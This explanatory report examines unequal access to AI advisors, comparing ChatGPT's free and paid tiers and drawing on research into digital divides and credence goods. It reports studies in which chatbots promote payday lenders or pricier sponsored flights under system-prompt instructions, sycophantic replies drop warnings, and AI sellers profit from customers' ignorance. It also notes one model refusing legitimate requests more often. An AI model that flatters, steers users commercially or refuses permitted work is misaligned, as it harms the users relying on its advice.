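# Unequal access to capable and well-aligned AI advisors

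## What AI advisors are and how they can differ in quality

An AI advisor is an AI system that a person consults about a personal decision, such as whether to see a doctor about a pain, sign a lease, or move savings into shares. Most AI advisors are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary language. An AI agent also acts for the person, for example by buying, negotiating or filing forms. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom report using AI for financial guidance, which may be more than consult a human financial advisor. Companies sell these systems in several versions, and people differ in how well they use them. This raises the question of whether poorer and less educated people will get worse advice than the rich,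 and how much that would harm them.

Suppose a woman needs $500 to repair the car she drives to work, and a payday lender offers her the money for two weeks at a fee of $75. She asks an AI advisor whether to accept. A good advisor would work out that 15% for two weeks is about 390% a year, ask whether she could repay $575 out of her next wages, and suggest cheaper options, such as paying the garage in instalments or borrowing from a credit union. If she has a credit card that charges 25% a year, borrowing the $500 on it for two weeks would cost her about $5.

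A less able advisor might read the 15% as a yearly rate and tell her that the loan is cheaper than her card. A flattering advisor could do the sum correctly but still praise her planning and help with the form, because she wrote that she had thought it all through. An advisor sponsored by a lender might name that lender and state the fee accurately, but never mention the garage or the credit union. She takes the same loan in each case, and each answer could read as fluently as the good one.

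Mistaking a fortnightly rate for a yearly one is a failure of capability, meaning how well a system can do a task. Flattering her and favouring a lender are failures of alignment with the user, meaning how far a system's advice serves the user's own interests, honestly and without favouring someone else. (Elsewhere in AI research, "alignment" often means that a system does what its developer intends. By that definition, a chatbot that promotes its owner's sponsor as intended is aligned.) Researchers call it sycophancy when a system tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who plans to borrow $50,000 to buy cryptocurrency, brushes aside the chatbot's warning and asks only for good rates. The sycophantic reply drops the warning and suggests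 lenders. A sound reply would accept that the choice is the user's but raise the risk again before helping with the search. Commercial steering is shifting advice towards what earns money for the provider or a sponsor.

A system can be capable without being aligned with its user. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested a case very close to the payday loan above. It gave ten chatbots a customer in serious financial trouble, along with background instructions to promote well-known payday lenders when that was "necessary for the user's benefit". The wording left every model free to decline. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders in at most 1% of trials. The other nine models did so in at least 60%, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the most capable models of their generation. When *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the test, two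 older OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in 200 trials out of 200, and ten open-weight models (which anyone may download and run) did so in 958 out of 1,000. Those counts are probably a little high, because the study searched the replies for keywords and so would count a warning against payday loans as a promotion. The paper estimates the error at under 2% from a reading of 30 replies, which is too few to establish a figure that low.

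More capable models aren't reliably better aligned, either. Wu and colleagues also had chatbots choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at about twice the price. Larger models treated users better than smaller ones did in the Claude and Gemini families, and slightly better among OpenAI's GPT models. In the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, larger models favoured the sponsor more. An advisor can also be aligned without being capable, like an honest friend who is bad at arithmetic.

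### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

A chatbot's answers depend on several stages of development, and a provider can cut costs more easily at some stages than at others. In pretraining, the developer has a model predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model (its "weights") whenever the model makes a mistake, until useful patterns build up. Pretraining supplies most of the model's information, including what a credit union is and how interest works, without programmers writing rules about loans. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

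A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers shape it further in post-training, and one of the main methods relies on human approval. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, and the developer then trains the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. This pushes models towards flattery because people have some preference for agreement, though the figures here suggest the effect is modest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public collections of human judgements and found a weaker preference than is usually assumed. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer more often than it was less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. But ties were the most common result in all three collections, and much of the agreement was warranted because the user was right. Developers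 also use other AI models as judges during training. When the judge's scoring criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, a small model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the criteria played them down.

A provider can also shape an advisor's answers through the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message that the user normally never sees. Wu and colleagues put their sponsorship instructions there. Maier and colleagues attribute the force of such instructions to the system prompt's privileged position. Researchers have proposed formalising that position by training models to rank the system prompt above whatever the user types. A provider can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, at almost no cost, and can give different customers different ones. It can also insert notes about the user, drawn from earlier conversations.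 Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, a larger effect than that of the marking schemes.

Advisors also differ in how much computing time the provider spends on each answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent progress to post-training and to this extra computing, whereas earlier gains came mostly from making models bigger. For the woman with the car, a few more steps might catch the error about the yearly rate. Extra reasoning can also change whom a model favours. In the flight test, it made models recommend the expensive sponsored flight 17.5 points more often to users who seemed well off. For users who seemed poor, the rate fell by 9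 points on average, but the margin of error included no change.

Companies offer their AI in free and paid tiers, each with its own models, limits and advertising. Two tiers that run the same model share its pretraining and its training on approval, so they have the same basic knowledge and the same basic tendency to flatter. They can still differ in the system prompt, in what the provider lets the model look up or remember, and in computing time. If the cheaper tier runs a smaller model, the two can differ at every stage. Economists use the term "versioning" for selling several qualities of one product so that buyers sort themselves by what they will pay.

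Price therefore affects capability much more directly than it affects alignment. Larger models and longer chains of reasoning cost the provider more money for every question, which gives it a reason to reserve them for paying customers, whereas an honest system prompt costs no more than a dishonest one. If cheaper tiers turn out to be less aligned with their users, the most likely reason is how the provider earns money from people who pay little or nothing. Another possibility is that small models are harder to train well.

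### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to map these differences. It is about AI agents, but most of it also applies to advisors. The paper defines agentic inequality as the disparities in power and outcomes that may follow from three kinds of differences in access to AI agents: availability, quality and quantity.

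Availability has two layers in their account. The first is whether an agent is offered at all, which depends on the market, the law and infrastructure. The second is whether a particular person can use it, which depends on its price, the languages it supports and the person's digital skills. If someone has a free chatbot on her phone but a poor command of the languages it handles well, it is formally available to her but she can't make much use of it.

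Quality covers five things: core intelligence (knowledge, reasoning and planning), speed, reliability, the use of outside tools such as databases and payment systems, and disposition, which Sharp and colleagues define as an agent's behavioural tendencies. Access to one can widen without access to the others. For example, intelligence may become cheap while the companies that control the useful databases keep the tools expensive. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality. They treat disposition mainly as a matter of manner, so that an aggressive agent does well in a negotiation and badly in customer service. Sycophancy and commercial steering are also part of disposition, and the loan example suggests that they deserve more weight than the framework gives them, because an advisor that quietly favours a lender could score perfectly on the other four.

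Quantity is the number of agents that a person can run at once. Several agents can try different approaches to a hard problem, although the benefit of adding more falls sharply when the agents are all alike. The number of agents hardly matters for a single question about a loan, beyond the value of a second opinion. It matters more for a firm that can run hundreds of agents, or when agents bargain against one another.

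In Sharp and colleagues' conceptual scheme, dependence, meaning how far people rely on agents for things they used to do themselves, magnifies all of these differences. They expect people with fewer alternatives to rely on AI more heavily, so that a bad answer or an interruption of service hurts them more. A richer borrower who gets bad advice about a loan may also have an accountant to ask, or a sister who works in a bank. Few measurements support the scheme so far. Sharp and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, the gap between free and premium agents on the same tasks and the use of agents by income group.

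### Why a worse advisor is hard to notice

In most markets customers punish poor quality by going elsewhere. This works for "search goods" such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, and for "experience goods" such as wine, which they can judge once they have drunk it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). It works badly for a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The term goes back to *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). The standard case is a car repair. The driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) adds the taxi driver who may be taking a stranger the long way round, and the doctor who may recommend the more profitable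 treatment. It also cites a Swiss study suggesting that people who can judge medical advice have fewer operations. In that study, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

The same problem arises with advice about money or health. If the woman takes the payday loan and repays it, she won't learn from the experience that the card would have cost $70 less. Luck makes advice even harder to judge, since sound advice about an investment can end in a loss.

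*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users notice differences in the quality of an AI advisor's advice. Participants took on the role of an investor, discussed four shares with an AI advisor and then ranked them, and the researchers compared each ranking with an expert's. All the advisors ran on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, under different instructions. Participants rated an advisor that was given their investor's preferences about the same as one that was not, although its users' rankings were closer to the expert's (a correlation of 0.31 against 0.11). In a second comparison, participants were more willing to use an advisor with an extroverted manner than a conscientious one (5.5 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale), although the extroverted advisor's users ranked the shares worse (0.12 against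 0.26). Each comparison had only about 30 people, and correlations based on rankings of four shares are noisy. The participants' failure to favour the better advisor is the more telling result, because it appeared even in the comparison where the advice differed most.

Even a careful reader would miss some faults. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of AI investment advice, found that recommendations followed the client's stated appetite for risk and took little account of age, income or how soon the client would need the money. Someone could notice this only by comparing the answers given to many different clients. Flattery may even improve an advisor's reputation. In the experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated the more sycophantic advisors, human or AI, as less manipulative. The advice concerned a charitable donation,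 and people gave about the same amount with or without it, so the flattery did no visible harm in that case.

When buyers cannot judge quality, their outcomes depend heavily on the seller's objective and whether they can find out what it is. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, set up small experimental markets in which only the seller knew whether a customer had a big problem or a small one, and could profit from the customer's ignorance. AI sellers generally earned more from human customers than human sellers did, at the customers' expense. When human sellers could choose the AI's objective and customers could see that choice, the markets did better than purely human ones, but this gain disappeared when the objective was hidden.

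### Two expectations

Some people expect AI to give everyone the expert help that only the rich could afford. Takayanagi and colleagues note that the price of human advice shuts out a large part of the population, and Choukhmane and colleagues note that no existing source of financial advice is cheap, widely accessible, personal and good all at once. Choukhmane's group had about 1,000 American adults write their own requests for financial advice, put the requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and simulated lifetimes of following the answers. By age 30, nearly everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings and held diversified funds, which is closer to what economic theory recommends than most people's actual finances are. The answers varied with how people asked, and requests from people with low financial literacy led to about 5% less wealth at 60 than requests from people with high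 literacy. The simulation assumed that people follow the advice for decades, which real users may not do.

Others expect AI to create tiers of advisors. Sharp and colleagues take both possibilities seriously, but think basic systems will probably be widely available while the most valuable uses remain unequal, with affluent people using premium agents to deal with hospitals, courts and public offices.

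If the hopeful view is right, a free advisor should do about as well as a paid one on ordinary people's questions, and studies should find a levelling effect, in which people who started out behind gain more from the tool. If ranks are forming, cheaper tiers should give measurably worse, more flattering or more commercial advice on questions that matter. Even where everyone has the same model, a usage gap, meaning differences in how, how much and how skilfully people use it, would add to the inequality.

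Both views could also be partly right, because the hopeful one compares a poor person's AI advisor with what she had before, which was often nothing, while the other compares it with what a rich person has now. The first comparison matters more for the woman with the broken car, because if a free chatbot steers her away from the payday lender, it makes little difference to her that someone else has a better one. But when her advisor or agent is opposing someone else's, over a rent increase or an insurance claim, the gap in quality can decide the outcome.

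## Who has access to which models

As of early December 2026, free ChatGPT users can ask unlimited questions, but they get a smaller model than most subscribers do. This arrangement is only a few months old. In February, according to FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026), free users had the same standard model as subscribers, GPT-5.2 Instant, for ten messages every five hours, after which ChatGPT switched them to a weaker model. For ordinary questions, the free and paid plans therefore differed mainly in how many messages users could send to the standard model.

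In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced unlimited text chats for the Free plan and for Go, the cheapest paid plan. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, became the default on both. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans got GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, and a slider that sets how much it thinks about each answer. Free users got a "Think" button, which gives Luna more time on a hard question.

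The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* objected that the button makes Luna reason for longer but never passes the question to a stronger model. Free users therefore lost the occasional access they had to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free default. Both were right, because OpenAI was comparing Luna with what free users had before, while The Decoder was comparing it with what subscribers had.

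The division continued in the next generation. Every ChatGPT tier got GPT-6 (Moon, 2026, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*), but that name covers several models. Plus, Pro and business customers began to receive GPT-6 Sol on October 7, and Free and Go users began to receive GPT-6 Luna a day later, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026, *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*). On November 23 OpenAI started giving subscribers GPT-6.2, a version of its newer Sol model tuned for conversation. Schock (2026), in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT*, reported that Free and Go users would not get it for now and that OpenAI had named no date.

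| Plan | Price per month | Chat model | Extra reasoning | Agent can use sites that require a login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | Think button | No |
| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | Think button | No |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6.2 | Adjustable | Yes |
| Pro | $100 or $200 | GPT-6.2 | Adjustable | Yes |

The Pro prices and the agent features come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) for August and September. The Go price comes from FreeAcademy in February, and the Plus price comes from *ChatGPT Free Just Got Smarter* (2026), published in June.

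ChatGPT's Go plan costs $8 a month and comes with the same chat model that free users get. Plus, at $20 a month, comes with a different one. Go subscribers also still see advertising (Fritz AI, *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026*, 2026). In February, they could make about 20 images a day, compared with two or three for free users. Someone who can afford $8 a month but not $20 is paying for quantity and convenience, and shouldn't expect better advice. Much of what Pro adds to Plus is also quantity. In September, Plus subscribers could use OpenAI's main voice model for three hours a day. Pro subscribers could use it for 15 hours a day at $100 a month, or without limit at $200.

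Free users can also go to another company. On the day of the GPT-6 rollout, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model at a tenth of its predecessor's price. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026) that one general ranking placed GPT-6 Luna behind both Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Such competition may do more for people who don't pay than any single company's pricing policy, because small models are the ones companies can afford to give away.

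### How much accuracy the paid plans buy

In its August announcement, OpenAI compared its free and paid models on financial, medical and legal prompts that required factual detail. Answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol.

If the old model made errors in 10 out of 100 answers, Luna would make errors in 3.8 and Sol in 3.2. Free users would get errors about 1.2 times as often as subscribers, which is a real disadvantage for anyone who asks about a drug dose. But the improvement free users got from this update was about ten times as large as the remaining gap.

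The test probably understates the difference on harder work. The Decoder found the gap between plans "hard to miss" in its own testing, and recalled a case where the older Instant model got a data analysis completely wrong while the larger reasoning model did not. The test also counts factual errors, so it doesn't measure flattery or commercial steering.

GPT-6 improved on these results for everyone. According to 华尔街见闻's account of OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), both Sol and Luna did better than their GPT-5.6 versions on nearly all measures of factual accuracy, including those for medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-6.2, the upgrade that only subscribers received, seems to have improved little on questions in these three fields. According to Schock's summary of its system card, it made up facts much less often than GPT-6 Sol on prompts where users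 had previously reported errors, but its error rate on difficult medical, legal and financial questions was comparable. OpenAI cautions that these tests don't measure how often errors occur in everyday use.

So the November release probably didn't widen the accuracy gap on these subjects much. But the comparison was between two models for subscribers and did not include GPT-6 Luna, so it isn't evidence that free and paid answers are now equally accurate.

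Newer models are worse in some respects, whichever plan a user has. Schock reports that GPT-6.2 refuses legitimate requests slightly more often than its predecessor and keeps more closely to OpenAI's default behaviour, even where users are entitled to change it. The free model became less aligned with users in one respect. 华尔街见闻 reported that on a test of whether a model avoids encouraging emotional dependence in teenagers, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.927 and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734.

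Answers from Luna, the free model, have also become longer. On a medical test called HealthBench Professional, its average answer grew from 2,920 characters to 5,289, while that of Sol, the paid model, grew from 2,894 to 4,360. Luna used to write about as much as Sol and now writes about a fifth more. The extra text may be useful, but people who read with difficulty could find it harder to find the sentence telling them to see a doctor.

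Subscribers can also get more accurate answers by moving the slider up and waiting longer, but it is unclear how often they do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the system card for the August models, says the company ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because the vast majority of usage happens there. Free users may account for most of that usage. But The Decoder notes that people largely ignored the menu ChatGPT once offered for choosing between models, and doubts that a finer set of controls will help them. If most subscribers also take the quick answer, the plans differ in ordinary use only as much as Sol and Luna do when both answer quickly. A free user who presses "Think" at the right moment might even get a better answer than a subscriber who never touches the slider.

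### What the agents can do

The plans differ more sharply in what ChatGPT can do on the user's behalf. Since August, all users have been able to find and book a restaurant table through ChatGPT, and free users can schedule up to three tasks, which run at most once a day. Plus and Pro subscribers can also have ChatGPT respond to events such as the arrival of an email, and can let it work on some websites that require a login.

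OpenAI says an agent can, for example, choose and sign up for an electricity or water plan for a new flat, book an appointment at the motor vehicle office, fill in a passport renewal and check the cost of an X-ray through an insurer's portal. The agent asks for confirmation before it pays or takes another consequential step. A free user can still ask how to renew a passport, and will probably get a good answer, but she has to fill in the form herself. Sharp and colleagues expected this divide between people with and without agents in dealings with hospitals and public offices. ChatGPT's plans already create it, although $20 a month is far less than the price of a human assistant.

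A reduced version of a feature is not always worse for free users. In June, OpenAI began extending personalised answers to the Free and Go plans, drawing on fewer past chats than it does for subscribers. The free version may therefore miss that a user has diabetes or is behind on the rent, but it may also flatter users slightly less, given what Bhattacharjee and colleagues found about user profiles.

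Some of the strongest AI advisors are for professionals. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) describes a legal version of the company's top model that came first in an evaluation covering 24 areas of law. Any customer of ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, can request it. OpenAI also has a version for clinicians in the United States, with nine apps that search medical research, clinical trials, drug information and other public healthcare sources. Patients and clients benefit from these tools if their doctor or lawyer uses them. A tenant who takes an eviction notice to the free version of ChatGPT may face a landlord whose law firm has the legal version.

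### Who uses AI and who pays for it

OpenAI said in August that 1 billion people use ChatGPT every week. But in *A handful of American households pay for AI*, Bisaha (2026) reported for NPR in June that only 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use, though sign-ups were growing.

The 3% figure limits how much the paid plans can have contributed to inequality so far. Even if all of those households were in the richest tenth, 70% of that tenth would still not be paying. Most well-off people who use AI at home therefore use the same free models as everyone else. This could change quickly if subscriptions spread, since $240 a year for Plus is 1.2% of a $20,000 income but only 0.12% of a $200,000 income.

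The figure also suggests that bad advice would do the most damage if it came from free models. Choukhmane and colleagues cite surveys finding that around half of American adults use AI for financial guidance. If about 3% of adults live in paying households, they make up only about 6% of these users, even if all of them ask AI about money. The rest depend on free products or on accounts that an employer or university provides, so a small fault in a free model will reach far more people than a large one in a premium model.

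*ChatGPT Free Just Got Smarter* says that roughly nine in ten ChatGPT users have never paid. A tenth of a billion users is 100 million people, whereas 3% of American households is about 4 million. Subscribers in other countries, people who have cancelled and plans bought for work would account for some of the difference, but both numbers are rough. Both indicate that paying is uncommon, but they don't establish how uncommon it is or how it varies with income or education.

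Some of the advantage of the well-off comes through work accounts, which household spending figures miss. A consultant whose firm buys ChatGPT Enterprise and allows personal use can ask GPT-6.2 about her mortgage without her household being counted in the 3%. Business plans cost about $20 to $25 a month per person in the spring, and an employer will more readily pay that for an analyst than for a cleaner. Paid access is therefore likely to be more common, and more unequal, than household spending suggests.

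### Access before and outside the public plans

Some organisations get new models before the public does, and the developers' own staff can use them earlier still. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on June 26. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026) reported that the model went to a small number of companies as part of OpenAI's continuing engagement with the US government. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). GPT-6 Astra, the largest model of its generation, also went first to a limited set of organisations, on September 3.

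These head starts have been short. GPT-5.6 Luna reached the free plan about six weeks after the GPT-5.6 preview, and GPT-6 Luna arrived five weeks after the first release of GPT-6 Astra. A delay of that length makes little difference to someone with a question about a payday loan. It could matter more if the early users were lenders or insurers who deal with the public.

Size is the more lasting difference, since free users get the smallest model of each generation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained both models with methods similar to those behind Astra, and presents them as a way to offer Astra's advances, including those in alignment, at lower cost. If that works, the smallest model should have much the same character as the largest but less ability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for a customer's hardest projects and Sol for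 everyday work. Most personal questions are closer to everyday work, so many people would gain little from Astra even if it were free.

Open-weight models limit how long any company can keep a given level of ability to itself. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Few households could run a model of that size, but a library, a charity or a credit union could rent computers to run one, choose its system prompt and offer it without advertising. A three-month lag would matter little for most questions about rent or debt. The bigger obstacles would be paying for the computing and persuading people to use the service.

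### The missing link between income and model

To find out whether poorer people get worse answers, a researcher would need to know the same person's income, which model answered her, and how good the answer was. These facts are recorded in different places, and few studies connect even two of them. OpenAI can see which plan and model a conversation used, but a subscription doesn't reveal the subscriber's income. A household survey can record income and whether anyone pays for a subscription, but not which model answered a particular question. Tests like OpenAI's measure the quality of answers to a fixed set of prompts, with no real user involved.

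Surveys asking people which model they use would be of limited help. The Decoder observes that many users assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT" and don't realise that the plans differ in quality, so they would struggle to say which model they had. The same person may also use a work account by day and a free one at night. A better study would ask a sample of rich and poor users to share their conversations, labelled with the model's name, and have doctors, lawyers and financial advisors grade the answers without knowing who had asked.

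## What earlier technologies show about gaps in use and skill

Until someone runs such a study, earlier technologies are among the best guides to what richer and poorer people will get from the same AI advisor. Newspapers, television, the internet and mobile phones spread far beyond the rich, and researchers have measured who gained from them. Better-educated people have usually gained more from new sources of information, but some simple phone services have helped poor people a great deal.

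### The knowledge gap

Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970), in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, proposed that when the media give a subject more attention, people of higher social status learn about it faster than people of lower status, so the gap in knowledge between them grows. This idea, known as the knowledge gap hypothesis, allows for everyone to learn something, as long as those who started ahead learn more.

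Opinion polls about travel to the moon fit the hypothesis well. In 1949, fewer than 20% of college-educated Americans expected people to get there within 20 years. By 1965, after years of news about satellites and astronauts, more than 80% did. Among Americans with only a grade-school education, the figure had reached just 38%.

Tichenor and colleagues gave five reasons to expect such gaps. Educated people read better. They already know more, which helps them notice and understand a new subject, and they have more people to discuss it with. They are more likely to seek out and remember news about science and public affairs. Finally, newspapers, which carried most of that news, wrote for educated readers and tended to drop a subject once it stopped being new, before everyone else had caught up.

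Their more direct tests gave weaker support. One compared two neighbouring American communities in 1959, a week into a newspaper strike in one of them. On an 11-question test of current events, college-educated people beat people with a high-school education by 1.08 points where the newspaper still appeared, and by only 0.44 points where it didn't. Losing the newspaper may have reduced educated people's knowledge more, but the community without it was also larger, more industrial and less well-off, and nobody had tested either one beforehand. In another test, 600 people in Minneapolis and St Paul read science articles and described what they had read. Education predicted understanding slightly better for subjects that had often been on the front page. But the correlations were small (0.28 at most), and for the first article each person read, the effect of publicity could have been due to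 chance.

Later studies confirmed that educated people know more about the news but reached different conclusions about whether coverage widens the gap. Hwang and Jeong (2009) pooled 71 results from 46 studies and found a moderate link between education and knowledge. According to *Knowledge Gap Research* (2010), a blog post about their analysis, the link did not strengthen over time or with more publicity, contrary to the hypothesis. Lind and Boomgaarden (2019) pooled studies from 1966 to 2018 in *What we do and don’t know* and found that more media information does widen the gap. They found that print and especially online media increased the gap, while television only maintained it.

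Tichenor and colleagues wondered whether television might be a "knowledge leveler", since watching it depends less on education. *Education, Need for Cognition, and Campaign Interest as Moderators of News Effects* tried to replicate studies in which television news had helped less-educated people more, and found mixed evidence. Television may spread knowledge more evenly than the web because everyone who watches the evening news sees the same items, whereas people online choose what to look up. A chatbot is like the web in this respect because it mostly answers the questions people think to ask.

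But Tichenor and colleagues proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis for science and public affairs, and said it would not necessarily apply to subjects that interest particular audiences, such as sports or lawn care. A tenant with an eviction notice has a strong reason to learn about evictions, whatever her level of education. The hypothesis is therefore a better reason to expect people to gain unequal general knowledge from AI than to expect them to get unequal help with urgent personal problems.

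### Access, skill and outcomes

Researchers first studied who had internet access and who did not, a gap that became known as the digital divide. As more people got online, researchers added a second level, covering how people use the internet and how skilfully. This second level was the field's main subject from 2005 to 2015, according to the review *Digital Divide*.

The sociologist Eszter Hargittai introduced the idea with an experiment in *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2002). She watched each of 54 randomly sampled internet users from the suburbs of a New Jersey county look for five things online: local cultural events, music to listen to, a comparison of presidential candidates' views on abortion, tax forms, and art by children. She set no time limit and encouraged people who wanted to give up to try again.

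Half of the participants found all five things, and ten people found three or fewer. Tax forms were found by 94% of people, but only 61% found the comparison of candidates. Even among the 27 people who found everything, times ranged from two and a half minutes to 30. People in their twenties spent an average of 8 minutes on the five tasks, and the three people over 70 averaged 24. People who had been online for two years or less found an average of 3.2 of the five things, compared with 4.5 for everyone else, although the newcomers were also older.

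Education made no clear difference. Among non-students, those without a degree found an average of 4.1 things, those with a college degree found 3.8, and those with a graduate degree found 4.4. However, Hargittai's sample was poorly suited to detecting a class gap, because about 40% of participants had a graduate degree, the median family income was above $80,000, and only eight non-students had no degree.

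Hargittai and a co-author studied 270 Americans aged 18 to 26 and found that those with more education and richer backgrounds used the web more for "capital-enhancing" activities, which are likely to improve a person's prospects. Online skill seemed to explain part of the difference.

The third level of the digital divide is outcomes, such as whether looking for work online leads to a job. Researchers have measured outcomes much less often than access or skill, even though access and skill matter mainly because they affect outcomes. They have also found that people who have the most trouble online tend to get the poorest help, even where help is available. An AI advisor could change this, since it can explain a benefits form at any hour to someone whose friends understand it no better than they do.

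### Faster arrival, wider gaps in use

Gaps between countries have shifted in a similar way, from access to use. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied how 25 technologies invented over the last two centuries, from mechanised spindles to the internet, spread through 139 countries. They found that new technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but that the gap in how intensively countries use them has grown.

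Their method starts from a graph of how much of a technology a country has each year, relative to the size of its economy. These curves have much the same shape everywhere. A country's curve lies further to the right if the technology arrived later, and lower if the country makes less use of it in the long run.

Comin and Mestieri estimate the delay from how quickly the curve flattens. Their equation represents this flattening with the term ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*), where *t* is the current year, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the delay before the country adopts the technology. The expression in brackets is the number of years since adoption. Its logarithm rises steeply at first and then levels off, rising ten times as fast two years after adoption as it does after twenty. A curve that is still bending sharply therefore indicates that the technology arrived recently, even if no one recorded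 the date.

Intensity of use is the difference in height that remains after adjusting for the delay, income and general trends. It is expressed relative to the average for Western countries, a group that includes Japan. Adjusting for income means that a country doesn't score low merely because its people can afford less of everything.

The delay averaged 42 years across all the technologies and countries, and the averages for individual technologies ranged from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet. Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends imply that an invention from 1820 took about 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 years to reach the others, while one from 1980 took about 11 and 14 years. But intensity of use outside the West fell from about 55% of the Western level for an invention from 1820 to 25% for one from 1980. When they put both trends into a model of economic growth,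 the income gap between Western and other countries grew 2.9-fold between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9-fold in reality.

The trend in intensity is much less regular than the trend in delays. The year of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West, and the average shortfall is larger for cars, invented in 1885, than for the internet. The study uses a data set released in 2009, when smartphones were new, so its long-run figures for mobile phones and the internet are projections from the early years of their spread.

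Comin (2014), in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, thinks the most natural candidate to explain the gap in use is knowledge. People learn to use a technology by working with the one before it, so countries that adopted earlier machines found it easier to use later ones. For this reason he doubts that poor countries can often "leapfrog" a stage of development, for instance by adopting mobile phones without ever building many landlines. If he is right, we can infer little from AI's rapid spread around the world about who will benefit from it. His findings are only an analogy for rich and poor people within one country, though, because countries also differ in their firms, roads and schools.

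### Online courses and home computers

Between 2012 and 2014, Harvard and MIT offered free online courses open to anyone with an internet connection. Hansen and Reich (2015), in *Democratizing education?*, examined who took 68 of these courses. American participants tended to live in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods than the average American, and among those who registered, people from better-off backgrounds were more likely to earn a certificate. These differences were larger among teenagers and young adults, for whom a free course might have led to a career.

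In data covering 164,198 people, each additional $20,000 in a neighbourhood's median income raised the odds of taking part in online classes by 27%, according to The New York Times' *Online Classes Appeal More to the Affluent*. At that rate, living in a neighbourhood $60,000 richer would roughly double the odds. Science Codex's *Even for free online education, socioeconomic disparities remain* reported that teenagers with a parent whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree had about 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate as similar teenagers in the same course whose parents had no such degree. For example, if 5% of the teenagers whose parents had no such degree earned a certificate, about 8% of the others would.

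Radio and television had disappointed in the same way before the courses did. Hansen and Reich recall that an American radio educator promised in 1932 to make the finest teachers available to everyone, and that a Ford Foundation report made a similar promise for television in 1961.

A Romanian programme called Euro 200 went further than free access and helped poor families buy a computer. It gave out about 35,000 vouchers in 2008, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The government ranked applicants by family income, so families just above and just below the cut-off were almost equally poor, but only those below it got a voucher. *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2011) compared these two groups, so differences in their children's results would mostly reflect the voucher.

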